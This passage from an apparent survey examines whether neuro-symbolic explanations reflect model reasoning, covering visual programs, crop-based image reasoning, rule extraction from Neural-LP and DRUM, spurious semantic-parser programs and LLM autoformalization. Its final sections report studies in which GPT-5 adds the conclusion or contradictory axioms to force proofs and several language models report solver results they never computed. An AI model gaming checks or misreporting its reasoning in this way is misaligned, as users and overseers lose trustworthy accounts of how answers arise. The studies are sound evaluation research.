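These experiments differ in what they compared as well as in their data. The image experiment compared architectures, and the flexible counting module may generalize well just because it is a more capable network. The text experiment compared training with and without extra labels marking where the relevant numbers are. Answering a question about a minimum mostly requires finding those numbers, so the labels might have helped whether or not the program became a better explanation. I would not infer from either result that faithful modules generally improve or harm generalization.

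### Fixed code in place of trained modules

Only a module with trainable parameters can learn to take over another module's work. NS-VQA, by Yi and colleagues, runs a program on a list of detected objects, and the program's steps are ordinary code. Its counting step returns the length of a list and doesn't use the picture, so it can't compensate for a bad list. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, by Jiayuan Mao and colleagues (2019), also uses fixed operations, but it learns concepts such as "red" from questions and answers instead of labelled objects. The steps in both systems perform the operations they are named after, so the remaining doubt is about grounding.

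Stein and colleagues examined this problem in Scallop, a system that trains perception networks through a fixed program. They compared it with a system that gets its symbols by prompting Gemini, a large pretrained model, without further training. When only Scallop answered correctly, its symbols were true in just 14% of cases on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects, and 16% on a task of identifying plants from their leaves. They were never true on CLUTRR, which asks about family relations in short stories.

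In one story, Benjamin is Timothy's uncle. Gemini extracted this fact correctly, but the program had no rule that led from it to an answer. Scallop incorrectly recorded Benjamin as Timothy's son, and from this the program derived the expected answer, "uncle". Training could reinforce the false symbol because it compensated for the missing rule.

These percentages don't measure how often Scallop's symbols are false overall, because they come from cases that the prompted system got wrong, and those cases are likely to be unusually hard. The leaf figure also depends on human judgement. Raters disagreed with Scallop about the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and its shape in 60%, but they hardly agreed with one another about texture.

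### Programs written by language models

In newer systems such as VisProg, a language model writes the program and pretrained vision models carry out its steps. In an example from the Allen Institute for AI, the question is whether a picture contains both ties and glasses. The program locates the ties and counts one, locates the glasses and counts none, and returns "no" because both counts must be above zero. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes such code as a "transparent, deterministic, and human-readable reasoning trace".

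The code does run as written, but it may not express the question. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ViUniT*, report that when such systems answer correctly, the program is wrong 33% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (2024), explains that the sample was 100 programs by CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, that had given correct answers to GQA questions. (That version says that only 33% were correct, but its other figures fit the later wording.)

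For the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?", one program searches for "plastic" and for "table" and answers "yes" if it finds either. It answers correctly when the picture shows a plastic table, but it would also answer "yes" for a wooden one. Panagopoulou and colleagues use unit tests to catch such programs. A language model generates descriptions of scenes with the correct answers, an image generator draws the scenes, and the system selects the program that passes the most tests. This method reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

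The tests miss some errors. In the supplement to *ViUniT* (2025), the winning program for the plastic tables passes all five tests. It loops over the tables it has found, but each time it checks the whole picture for a plastic table instead of checking that table. The two annotators who rated the programs also agreed only moderately on which were correct.

A check of VisProg seems to contradict this finding. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual inspection of 100 examples from each of three datasets, which traced most errors to the vision models and very few to the programs. In one example, a correct program checked whether a laptop was made of plastic, but the vision model wrongly answered "no". The two findings are compatible because an analysis of wrong answers misses bad programs that happen to give right answers. The language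 models that wrote the programs may also have differed in ability.

Some systems have their own version of the direct-answer module. ViperGPT, which writes Python code that calls vision models, can pass the whole question to a single vision-language model if its program fails, for example by finding no object. According to *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024), ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA is 47.3% with this backup and 26.0% without it. When an answer comes from the backup, the program shows the failed attempt rather than how the answer was produced.

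A language model doesn't need to write the rule if it is known in advance. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used a vision-language model to recognize the digits or shapes in a picture and a fixed logic circuit to apply the rule. They tested this system on pictures with more objects than the training pictures contained. It was consistently accurate on addition, exclusive-or and a comparison of shapes and colours, while ViperGPT's robustness varied from task to task. A fixed circuit solves the problem of wrong programs for tasks with one explicit rule, but most questions about photographs don't have such a rule.

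### Image crops that the model ignores

Other recent models mix written reasoning with calls to image tools, most often to crop and enlarge part of a photograph. The crop looks like evidence for the answer, and Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, checked this on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs. For questions that two models had answered correctly, they asked GPT-4o whether any crop contained an object the question asked about. The share with such a crop was 57% for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. They then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for useful crops, which greatly increased the share.

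A crop can show the right object without influencing the answer. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced each model's first crop with either one that contained the target or a random one that didn't, and checked whether the model's next piece of reasoning matched what the crop showed.

| Model | Reports a target that is absent | Denies a target that is present |
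|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reports the target as present almost regardless of what the crop contains, while CodeV usually reports it as absent. Training CodeV to crop the right region did not teach it to describe that region correctly.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are too easy. The models still receive the whole photograph, and cropping raises the accuracy of DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV by at most 3 points, even though they crop on more than 94% of questions. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without cropping rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent targets rose from 51.7% to 100%. As with find and the flexible counting module, training does little to correct a step that the answer doesn't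 need.

They trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions it answered more accurately when given the correct crop, and they updated the selection of questions as the model improved. They also rewarded it for answering without a crop when it could do so reliably. FaithTWI correctly recognized whether the target was present in 94.5% of the substituted crops, and its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the model it started from.

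## Logical rules extracted from Neural-LP and DRUM

Neural-LP and its successor DRUM learn to predict missing facts, and a separate procedure then extracts logical rules from their trained weights. The names in these rules come from the data, so the main doubt is whether the rules match what the model computes.

Neural-LP and DRUM work on knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "New York is in the USA" and "Uber has an office in New York". Each fact links two entities by a named relation. Even the largest knowledge graphs are missing facts, and knowledge-graph completion is the task of predicting them. For example, a model could infer from the two facts above that Uber has an office in the USA.

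Many systems predict missing facts using a learned vector for every entity. These vectors give no readable reason for a prediction and are useless for an entity that was absent from training. A logical rule about cities and countries, by contrast, applies immediately to a new company. When the training and test facts shared no entities, a vector method called TransE ranked the right answer in its top ten for 0.01% of queries on WordNet, a graph of English word meanings, while Neural-LP did so for 94.5%.

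### Rules as products of matrices

Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, introduced Neural-LP. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who built the Sudoku transformer.) They represent each relation as a matrix with one row and one column per entity. In the matrix for "mother", a 1 in Ann's row and Mary's column means that Mary is Ann's mother. Multiplying two matrices follows one relation after the other, so the entry for Ann and Tom in

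*M*(mother) · *M*(brother)

is the number of people who are Ann's mother and have Tom as a brother. The rule "a mother's brother is an uncle" corresponds to this product, and a longer chain of relations corresponds to a longer product.

Ideally, the model would learn a separate confidence for every possible chain. But a standard dataset from Freebase, a graph of general facts, has 237 relations and therefore more than 13 million three-step chains for each relation to be predicted. Neural-LP instead gives each relation a weight at each step. For two steps, the score is

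(Σ *a*ₖ *M*ₖ) · (Σ *b*ₖ *M*ₖ)

where *a*ₖ is the weight of relation *k* at the first step and *b*ₖ its weight at the second. Three steps then need only 711 weights. The weights at each step sum to 1, and ordinary gradient training can adjust them. A further set of weights lets the model skip steps, so it can also learn shorter rules.

To recover the rules, one multiplies out the product and records the coefficient of each chain. Yang and colleagues treat this coefficient as the rule's confidence and call logical rules interpretable. One of their Freebase rules, that people marry in a place within the country of their nationality, has a confidence of 1.00, but only because they divide every confidence by the highest one for the same relation. Under strict logic, the rule implies that every French person marries in every French town, so it is useful only as a weighted hint for ranking candidates.

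### Correct rules that bring wrong ones with them

Suppose Neural-LP should learn two rules for "uncle": a mother's brother is an uncle, and so is a cousin's father. It needs weight on "mother" and "cousin" at the first step and on "brother" and "father" at the second. If each of these weights is 0.5, the product contains four chains:

| Chain | Confidence | Person it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| mother, brother | 0.25 | an uncle |
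| cousin, father | 0.25 | an uncle |
| mother, father | 0.25 | a grandfather |
| cousin, brother | 0.25 | another cousin |

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the product of the two wrong chains' confidences always equals the product of the two correct chains' confidences. At least one wrong chain therefore always has a confidence as high as the weaker correct chain's, or higher.

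Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues (2019) prove more generally in *DRUM* that if a model of this form learns two three-step rules with no step in common, it must also learn at least two other rules whose confidence is no lower than that of the weaker one. For Neural-LP, the result applies to rules of the maximum length. Neural-LP has a single list of weights for each step and multiplies one weight from each list to get a chain's confidence, so a table of all chain confidences, with one dimension per step, can only have rank one.

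DRUM adds up several such products, each with its own weights. One product can put all its weight on "mother, brother" and another on "cousin, father", so no crossed chains appear. With as many products as there are rules, DRUM can represent any set of rules with any confidences, though training may not find the right set.

On a dataset of family relations, two of Neural-LP's three highest-ranked rules for "wife" were wrong, and so were two of the three for "son". One of the wrong rules for "son" was that a brother is a son. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this error to the top-ranked rule, that a son's brother is also a son, because it puts weight on "brother". Their theorem doesn't quite cover this case, since the wrong rule has one step and the top-ranked rule has two, but the shared weight is a plausible cause.

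They also asked two computer science students to go down each system's ranked list and mark the first wrong rule. The students didn't know which system had produced which list.

| Relation | Correct rules before the first error, Neural-LP | Correct rules before the first error, DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2 | 5 |
| sister | 3 | 10 |
| uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM's lists have faults too. One of its top three rules for "brother" is that two nephews of the same person are brothers, although they may be cousins. The larger limitation of this test is that the students judged whether the rules are true of families, which doesn't show how much each rule, true or false, affects the model's predictions.

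### One path or two

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) compares the extracted rules with the model itself. Yang and colleagues had used the model's scores to rank candidates, so the comparison needs a threshold above which a fact counts as predicted. The rules are sound if the model predicts every fact they derive, and complete if they derive every fact the model predicts. Faithful rules are both sound and complete. These conditions must hold for every possible set of input facts, so this is a strict form of behavioural faithfulness.

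Suppose the uncle model has a threshold of 0.4, and the graph records only that Ben is Ann's cousin and that Tom is Ben's father. One path leads from Ann to Tom, so the score is 0.25 and the model predicts nothing. If the graph also records that Ben's sister Cara is Ann's cousin and Tom's child, there are two paths, so the score is 0.5 and the model predicts that Tom is Ann's uncle.

The model predicts that Tom is an uncle when it has both Ben and Cara as evidence, but not when it has Ben alone. Neither keeping nor dropping the rule "a cousin's father is an uncle" describes this behaviour faithfully. Keeping it makes the extracted rules unsound, because they conclude that Tom is an uncle from Ben alone. Dropping it makes them incomplete, because no rule then explains the prediction from Ben and Cara together.

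The contributions of different rules can also add up. If the graph contains only Ben and the fact that Tom is the brother of Ann's mother, each rule contributes 0.25. Neither rule is enough by itself, but together they lead the model to predict again that Tom is an uncle.

Yang and colleagues define a candidate's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply it, which would count each rule once, but their matrix product counts a rule once for every path that satisfies it. Counting paths may be a sensible way to weigh evidence in noisy data, but a reader of the extracted rules would not know that the model does this.

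### What holds for Neural-LP

Soundness is easy to guarantee. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are sound if only those with confidence above the model's own threshold are kept. This holds because the weights are never negative, so other paths can only raise the score. With a lower cut-off, the rules can be unsound.

Completeness is impossible to guarantee because, for some Neural-LP models, no set of rules in Datalog, a standard language of if-then rules, is faithful. For example, a rule might be intended to make Tom Ann's uncle if he is the father of two of her cousins, *z*₁ and *z*₂. But in Datalog both variables can stand for the same cousin, so the rule also applies when he is the father of only one.

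Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 datasets and extracted the largest set of rules that their theorem guarantees to be sound. On the datasets from Freebase and from NELL, another graph of general facts, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On those from WordNet, they typically derived 5% to 30%. Someone with these rules would therefore have no explanation for most of the model's predictions. One cause is that the confidence of a three-step rule is a product of seven weights. If each weight is 0.5, the confidence is about 0.008, and a threshold of 0.01 excludes the rule.

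Tena Cucala and colleagues solve this by changing the model to max-Neural-LP, in which only the strongest path determines the score. Tom's score is 0.25 however many children he has. With the threshold at 0.2, the model predicts from one cousin that he is an uncle, as the rule does. They prove that the original extraction procedure is always faithful for these models if it uses the model's threshold. The rule also describes how the model reaches its prediction, because the path it describes is the only one that contributes to the score.

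The crossed chains remain, however, and a faithful list of rules has to include them because they affect the model's predictions. For example, the uncle model with a threshold of 0.2 predicts that a mother's father is an uncle.

The restriction had little downside in their tests. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score than Neural-LP on 11 of the 12 datasets and took about as long to train. On two WordNet datasets, its accuracy on an equal mix of true and false facts was 27% and 17%, compared with 48% and 46% for Neural-LP, but Neural-LP had found fewer than 1% of the true facts in those datasets.

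### Faithful rules for DRUM

DRUM also counts paths. In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for it. The extracted rules are sound if the cut-off is high enough, but some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program. In their experiments, the rules extracted by the usual method covered less than 7% of DRUM's predictions.

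They also show that faithful extraction is always possible in a richer language, in which a rule can require two entities to be different. In their example, a model diagnoses flu only in someone who has had contact with at least two flu patients. With ← for "if" and ∧ for "and", the extracted rule is

diagnose(*x*, *y*) ← contact(*x*, *z*₁) ∧ diagnose(*z*₁, *y*) ∧ contact(*x*, *z*₂) ∧ diagnose(*z*₂, *y*) ∧ *z*₁ ≠ *z*₂

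For each chain, the algorithm works out how many paths along it would be enough to pass the threshold alone. A chain with a confidence of 0.25 needs two paths to pass a threshold of 0.4. Several weak chains can also pass the threshold together, so the algorithm must check every combination of path counts across all chains. With twelve family relations, each of which DRUM can follow in both directions, there are 600 chains of one or two steps. If every two-step chain could count zero, one or two times, there would be about 10²⁸² combinations for a single predicted relation. Nobody could carry out that extraction or read its result, even though the guarantee holds.

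A practical alternative is to explain only the predictions made from one fixed set of facts. For each predicted fact, a second algorithm produces a rule that includes every kind of path that contributed to it. This took under three minutes on every benchmark. But the list of rules can be as long as the list of predictions, and it may not cover predictions from new facts. Wang and colleagues admit that their rules may be hard to interpret because they have so many conditions.

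The other option is to restrict the model, as with max-Neural-LP. SMDRUM uses only the strongest path within each of DRUM's products but still adds the products together. Its faithful rules don't need counting, but extracting them can take exponential time. MMDRUM uses only the strongest path overall, and a faithful list of simple chains can be extracted from it in under three minutes. However, MMDRUM can't learn a rule with two conditions on the same pair, such as that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there.

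These are the F1 scores on six of the 13 datasets:

| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, version 4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| NELL, version 1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL, version 4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WordNet, version 2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| WordNet, version 3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM scores within two points of DRUM on all four Freebase datasets and three of the four NELL datasets. It scores 6 to 14 points lower on WordNet and more than 50 points lower on the remaining NELL dataset. So a designer can often get faithful and simple rules with little loss in performance, but has to train both models to know how large the loss is.

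On the family data, the most restricted model did best. One of MMDRUM's highest-scoring rules for this data is that the brother of someone's uncle is also that person's uncle. This is not always true, because an uncle's brother may be the person's father. The extraction is faithful, so the model does make this inference, and a person who reads the rule has found a real error in the model.

### Accuracy lost in newer rule learners

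*GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025) learns rules whose conditions can branch or form loops instead of following a single chain. It assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each entity that a variable could stand for, and combines conditions by taking the lowest score. Once every condition specifies one definite relation, extra paths can't raise the score.

In a trained model, however, the weight for one condition is often spread over several relations, so anyone extracting a rule has to choose which relations to include. Johnson and colleagues take the relations with the most weight until these hold 25% of the total, and join them with "or". Under one resulting rule, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some third person, Y is that person's brother, and Y is X's aunt or uncle. The last condition allows Y to be an aunt, but the second requires Y to be a brother. They see this as a compromise between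 a rule for uncles and their nieces and a rule for aunts and their nieces. They tried several ways of extracting rules and found that none worked best for every rule.

The extracted rules predict less accurately than the trained model. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right answer ranked first, averaged over ten runs. Kinships contains kin terms from an Aboriginal Australian community, and UMLS contains medical concepts.

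| Dataset | Trained model | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 93.2 | 68.4 |
| Kinships | 73.5 | 61.7 |
| UMLS | 87.8 | 71.2 |

The exact figures are doubtful. Johnson and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second place and so on. It can't be lower than the share of right answers in first place, yet for Family they report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.90 and a first-place share of 93.2%. Both measures still show a large loss, with the mean reciprocal rank on Family falling from 0.90 to 0.66, so the rules a person reads are a noticeably worse predictor than the model that gave the answers.

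A similar loss affects neural networks built to imitate disjunctive normal form, which is a list of "and" conditions joined by "or". Baugh, Perreault and Baugh (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, trace part of it to single nodes that encode several rules at once. Suppose a node adds 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C, and switches on at 3. It computes "A and either B or C". A translation that turns every weight into a condition gives "A and B and C", which misses the cases where A is true but only one of B and C is. They split such nodes into smaller ones before the translation, in this case one for "A and B" and one for "A and C". This brings the accuracy of the rules closer to that of the network.

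When extracted rules cannot match a model exactly, researchers measure how often the two agree. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a simple graph network that classifies nodes. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, 77 rules agreed with the model on 90.7% of test cases, while an older method's 318 rules agreed on 78.6%. On PubMed, 31 rules agreed on 99.9%. The paper's rule sets are not guaranteed to agree with the model on other data, but they are short enough to read and cover far more than the few percent that the sound rules for Neural-LP and DRUM covered.

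*Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025) points out that a large rule set with many inactive rules makes it hard to see how the system reasons. The paper finds much smaller sets that still predict competitively.

Good predictions don't show that a model follows a given rule. On the family data, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a graph network called CompGCN ranked answers better than UniKER, a competing model, but broke strict rules about seven times as often.

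*SLogic* (2025) criticizes most rule learners for giving each rule one confidence weight for the whole graph, and instead computes a weight from the facts around each query. People can still read the rule, but to understand a prediction they would also need to know why the network gave the rule that weight for that query. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which uses vectors to choose a rule for each input, has the same difficulty.

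All these rules are readable partly because a knowledge graph supplies the names of its relations. Johnson and colleagues also trained GLIDR on handwritten digits, where it had to learn its own relations between small patches of the image. The rule for the digit 1 relied heavily on a relation that linked the left edges of vertical lines to similar right edges. The rule identified this relation only by a number, so people had to look at which patches it connected to find out what it meant.

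## Language models that translate a problem into logic for a solver

A logic program can't answer a question asked in ordinary language until the question has been translated. A semantic parser translates it into a logical form, a small program that a computer runs on a table or database to get the answer. Early parsers learned from questions that experts had paired with logical forms. Writing logical forms by hand is laborious, as *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker* (2018) points out, so researchers began to train parsers on questions and answers alone. During this training, the parser searches for logical forms that return the right answer and becomes more likely to produce them.

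Some of those logical forms return the right answer without expressing the question's meaning. Researchers call them spurious programs, and they are the language equivalent of reasoning shortcuts.

### A right answer from the wrong program

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give the example of a table of an athlete's results and the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The table below shows the original results next to a version that they changed:

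| Year | Original venue | Position | Time | Changed venue | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 | Finland | 7th | 46.62 |
| 2003 | Finland | 1st | 46.69 | Germany | 1st | 180.32 |
| 2005 | Germany | 11th | 46.62 | China | 1st | 47.12 |
| 2007 | Thailand | 1st | 182.05 | Hungary | 7th | 182.05 |
| 2008 | China | 7th | 180.32 | – | – | – |

A correct program takes the rows with a 1st place, picks the last one in the table and returns its venue, Thailand. A spurious program takes the same rows but picks the one with the longest time. It also returns Thailand, because the 2007 race there was a relay and took much longer. On the changed table, the correct program returns China and the spurious one returns Germany. A person can therefore identify the spurious program by answering the question for the changed table, without reading the program.

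Another spurious program subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for that year. In the original table that year is 2007, so the answer is again Thailand. On another modified version of the table, the correct program returns Finland and this one returns China.

Pasupat and Liang applied this test to 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables. On average, about 25,000 logical forms gave the right answer to a question. For each question, they generated 30 altered versions of the table and chose the five whose answers would rule out the most forms. They then asked crowd workers for those answers on a sample of the questions. The workers' answers eliminated every form for 11.3% of the questions and the correct forms for 9%, partly because of workers' mistakes. For the remaining questions, they eliminated 92.1% of the spurious forms.

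Without such a test, training can reinforce spurious programs, which give the right result for the wrong reason. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an instruction tells the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 produces the same final scene. A parser trained on this program may learn that "yellow hat" means "red shirt". In the paper's data, an average of at least 1,600 programs per example gave the right result, and almost all of them were spurious.

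The standard training method favours whichever successful program is already more probable, as with the digit reader that drifted towards 4 and 4. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the training update. Short programs also start out more probable because they require fewer choices. With ten equally likely options at each step, a three-step program starts with a probability of one in a thousand and a six-step program with one in a million.

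Guu and colleagues added randomness to the search and gave successful programs more equal weight in training. This beat the previous best accuracy on the hardest of their three tasks by more than 30 percentage points. Equal weighting doesn't favour the correct program on any single example. The model can still learn to prefer it over many examples, because a program that reads "yellow hat" as "red shirt" will fail whenever different people wear them.

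### Formulas written by language models

In 2023, several groups replaced the trained parser with a general-purpose language model. The model writes formulas or code, from which a solver computes the answer. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines the model's step, autoformalization, as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of a sentence.

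Logic-LM, by Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), gives a language model instructions and a few worked examples. The model then writes the problem's facts, rules and question in a symbolic language. A solver suited to the problem derives the answer, and a last step translates it into ordinary language. If the solver returns an error message, the model can use it to revise the formulas.

LINC, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), translates problems into first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects. It generates ten translations, sends each to a theorem prover and takes a majority vote of the results. SatLM (2023) has the model write constraints in Python syntax and copy the original sentences next to them as comments, which made the translations more accurate. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, by Lyu and colleagues (2023), also has a model write symbolic steps for a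 solver to run.

None of these systems trains the translator on answers to the task, so training doesn't reward it for writing spurious programs on that task, though it can still write them.

### What the solver guarantees

Let *P* stand for the formulas that express the premises and *C* for the formula that expresses the conclusion. The solver's answer is

- true, if *P* and "not *C*" cannot hold together
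- false, if *P* and *C* cannot hold together
- uncertain, in all other cases.

If the solver works properly, its answer follows from the formulas, however many steps the derivation takes. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The solver uses only the formulas, so no extra information can reach it through decimals or vectors. Anyone who edits a formula and reruns the solver will get the answer that follows from the edited formulas.

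The solver can't guarantee that the formulas match the text. One of Olausson and colleagues' examples has the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The model translated them as

∀*x* ∀*y* (Person(*x*) ∧ Reads(*x*, *y*) ∧ Book(*y*) → Gains(*x*, Knowledge))

Reads(Harry, Walden)

The prover answered "uncertain" when asked whether Harry gains knowledge, because no formula states that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. In another example, the model used a single symbol, NaziGermanPolitician, for Heinrich Schmidt, so the prover couldn't conclude that he was German. A person sees the word "German" in this symbol, which the prover treats as an arbitrary label. Readable names can therefore make it harder to notice that a translation leaves out a fact.

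The solver also can't guarantee that the model wrote the formulas before settling on an answer. A language model might guess the answer from the text and then choose formulas that lead to it, and the resulting proof would be just as valid.

### Formulas that run and formulas that match the text

In the original Logic-LM tests, the solver could run nearly all the formulas GPT-4 wrote for artificially generated puzzles. It could run 79.9% of those for FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, and only 32.6% of those for questions from the US law school admission test. Revising formulas in response to error messages raised these shares to 85.8% and 39.8%. Among the formulas that ran, the share with the right answer fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9% on FOLIO and from 60.0% to 58.8% on the law school questions. Error messages help the model write formulas that run, but those formulas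 can still misrepresent the problem.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting both the share of formulas that run and how often those give the right answer. The second figure doesn't measure how many of the formulas match the text, because a wrong translation can still give the right answer. If the question is whether Harry owns a bicycle, the faulty formulas about him give the correct answer, "uncertain". That is the correct answer to 69 of the 203 problems in one version of FOLIO. Translations that dropped every premise would get all 69 right, provided none of the conclusions is true or false by logic alone.

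In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested the translation itself. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 these 203 problems and 100 from another dataset, and ran each test three times. The models wrote the premises as axioms in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. When a model did everything in one pass, Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of its code. Earlier work with models such as GPT-4 produced successful proofs only 10% to 15% of the time.

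Kim and colleagues tested whether the models would distort a translation to reach a requested answer. They asked the models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If the premises are consistent, faithful translations can't support both proofs. In some runs, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the requested answer. After the researchers removed FOLIO problems with faulty premises or labels, both proofs succeeded on at most four of the remaining problems in any condition. On the other dataset, both succeeded on 3 to 11 of the 100 problems, though some of those questions were ambiguous. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models did not systematically exploit the translation when they worked in one pass.

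This is good evidence that models don't routinely write formulas to reach a chosen answer, but weaker evidence that the formulas are right. The main warning signs were wrong answers and proofs in both directions, and a bad translation that gives the expected answer once produces neither. The researchers also checked a sample of correct answers, but acknowledge that they may have missed unfaithful translations.

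Even the analysis of wrong answers is hard to interpret. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and rated 95 of them faithful. But a valid proof from a faithful translation should not give a wrong answer, so many of these cases probably involve wrong labels, ambiguous wording or errors that the judge missed.

One FOLIO problem shows how a wrong translation can still give the right answer. The problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether the country won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that a country winning the most medals in the host city wins the most at the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as "the United States won the most medals in the last Olympics". This is identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial, and the answer, "true",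 was correct. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The judging model did not detect the error.

Removing the fact that the Games took place in Tokyo would have exposed this problem. The conclusion should then be unprovable, but with DeepSeek-R1's translation, Lean would still accept the proof because it never uses that fact. Like changing the athlete's results, this intervention tests whether the answer depends on the right facts.

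A model can also translate the same text into different formulas on different runs, and a formula that changes this way is a poor guide to how the model understood the text. Kim and colleagues found that a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. When models wrote the translation and the proof in separate stages, they gave the same answer in all three runs on 61% to 72% of problems, compared with 82% to 94% in the ordinary one-pass test.

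### When the solver can't reach an answer

If a formula doesn't run, Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought, in which the language model reasons step by step in ordinary language. GPT-4's formulas ran on 32.6% of the law school questions and gave the right answer 60.0% of the time when they ran, so the solver correctly answered about 19.6% of all questions. The whole system answered 43.0% correctly, so the fallback supplied the other 23.4 percentage points, more than half of the right answers. On FOLIO, it supplied about a fifth. For all the fallback answers, the formulas are a record of a failed attempt, like the visual programs that ViperGPT abandons when it passes a question to its backup model.

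At least the system knows when it has used the fallback. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a failed proof led to changes in the formulas themselves. The model first wrote the axioms and then, in a separate stage, received instructions to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. After excluding two cases with faulty data, the researchers had the judging model classify the rest:

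| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| A common-sense fact missing from the text | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Other changes, or additions judged faithful | 4 |

Adding the conclusion or a contradiction as an axiom makes any proof trivial, because anything follows from contradictory axioms and the conclusion follows from itself. The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. On FOLIO, 70.5% of GPT-5's "true" and "false" answers were right in this experiment, compared with 93.8% in the one-pass test. The design may have encouraged the problem, since the second stage could not send a faulty translation back for correction. GPT-5 didn't always rely on its additions. In the Tokyo problem, it added the conclusion as an axiom and Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain".

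DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors mostly arose earlier, in the translation, where a comparison of the two stages can't detect them.

A third possibility is that the model presents its own answer as the result of formal reasoning. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this with real non-disclosure agreements. Five language models translated a contract clause and a claim about it into first-order logic. The task was to classify the claim as entailed by the clause, contradicted by it, or neutral if neither applied. The researchers ran the formulas through Z3, a widely used solver. They also asked each language model to run the solver on its formulas and classify the claim.

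| Language model | Its answer from the text | Its answer from the formulas | Z3's answer from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every language model was more accurate than the solver that used its formulas. With formulas from DeepSeek and Llama, the solver did worse than always answering "neutral", which would score 48%. All five models sometimes reported a result that disagreed with the solver's because they hadn't carried out the formal reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A user would see a formula and an answer that appears to follow from it, but the model had reached the answer in some other way.

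A language model can read an English name such as "ConfidentialInformation" and fill in an assumption that the formulas leave out, which Z3 can't do. The answer is then right more often, but the formulas no longer explain it. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the language model wrote the formulas and then answered without a prover, and found it no better than answering directly.

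When the solver fails, designers can have the system report no answer, which preserves the guarantee, or use the language model's answer and lose the guarantee. A system that uses the language model's answers should at least label them.

### Checking the translation

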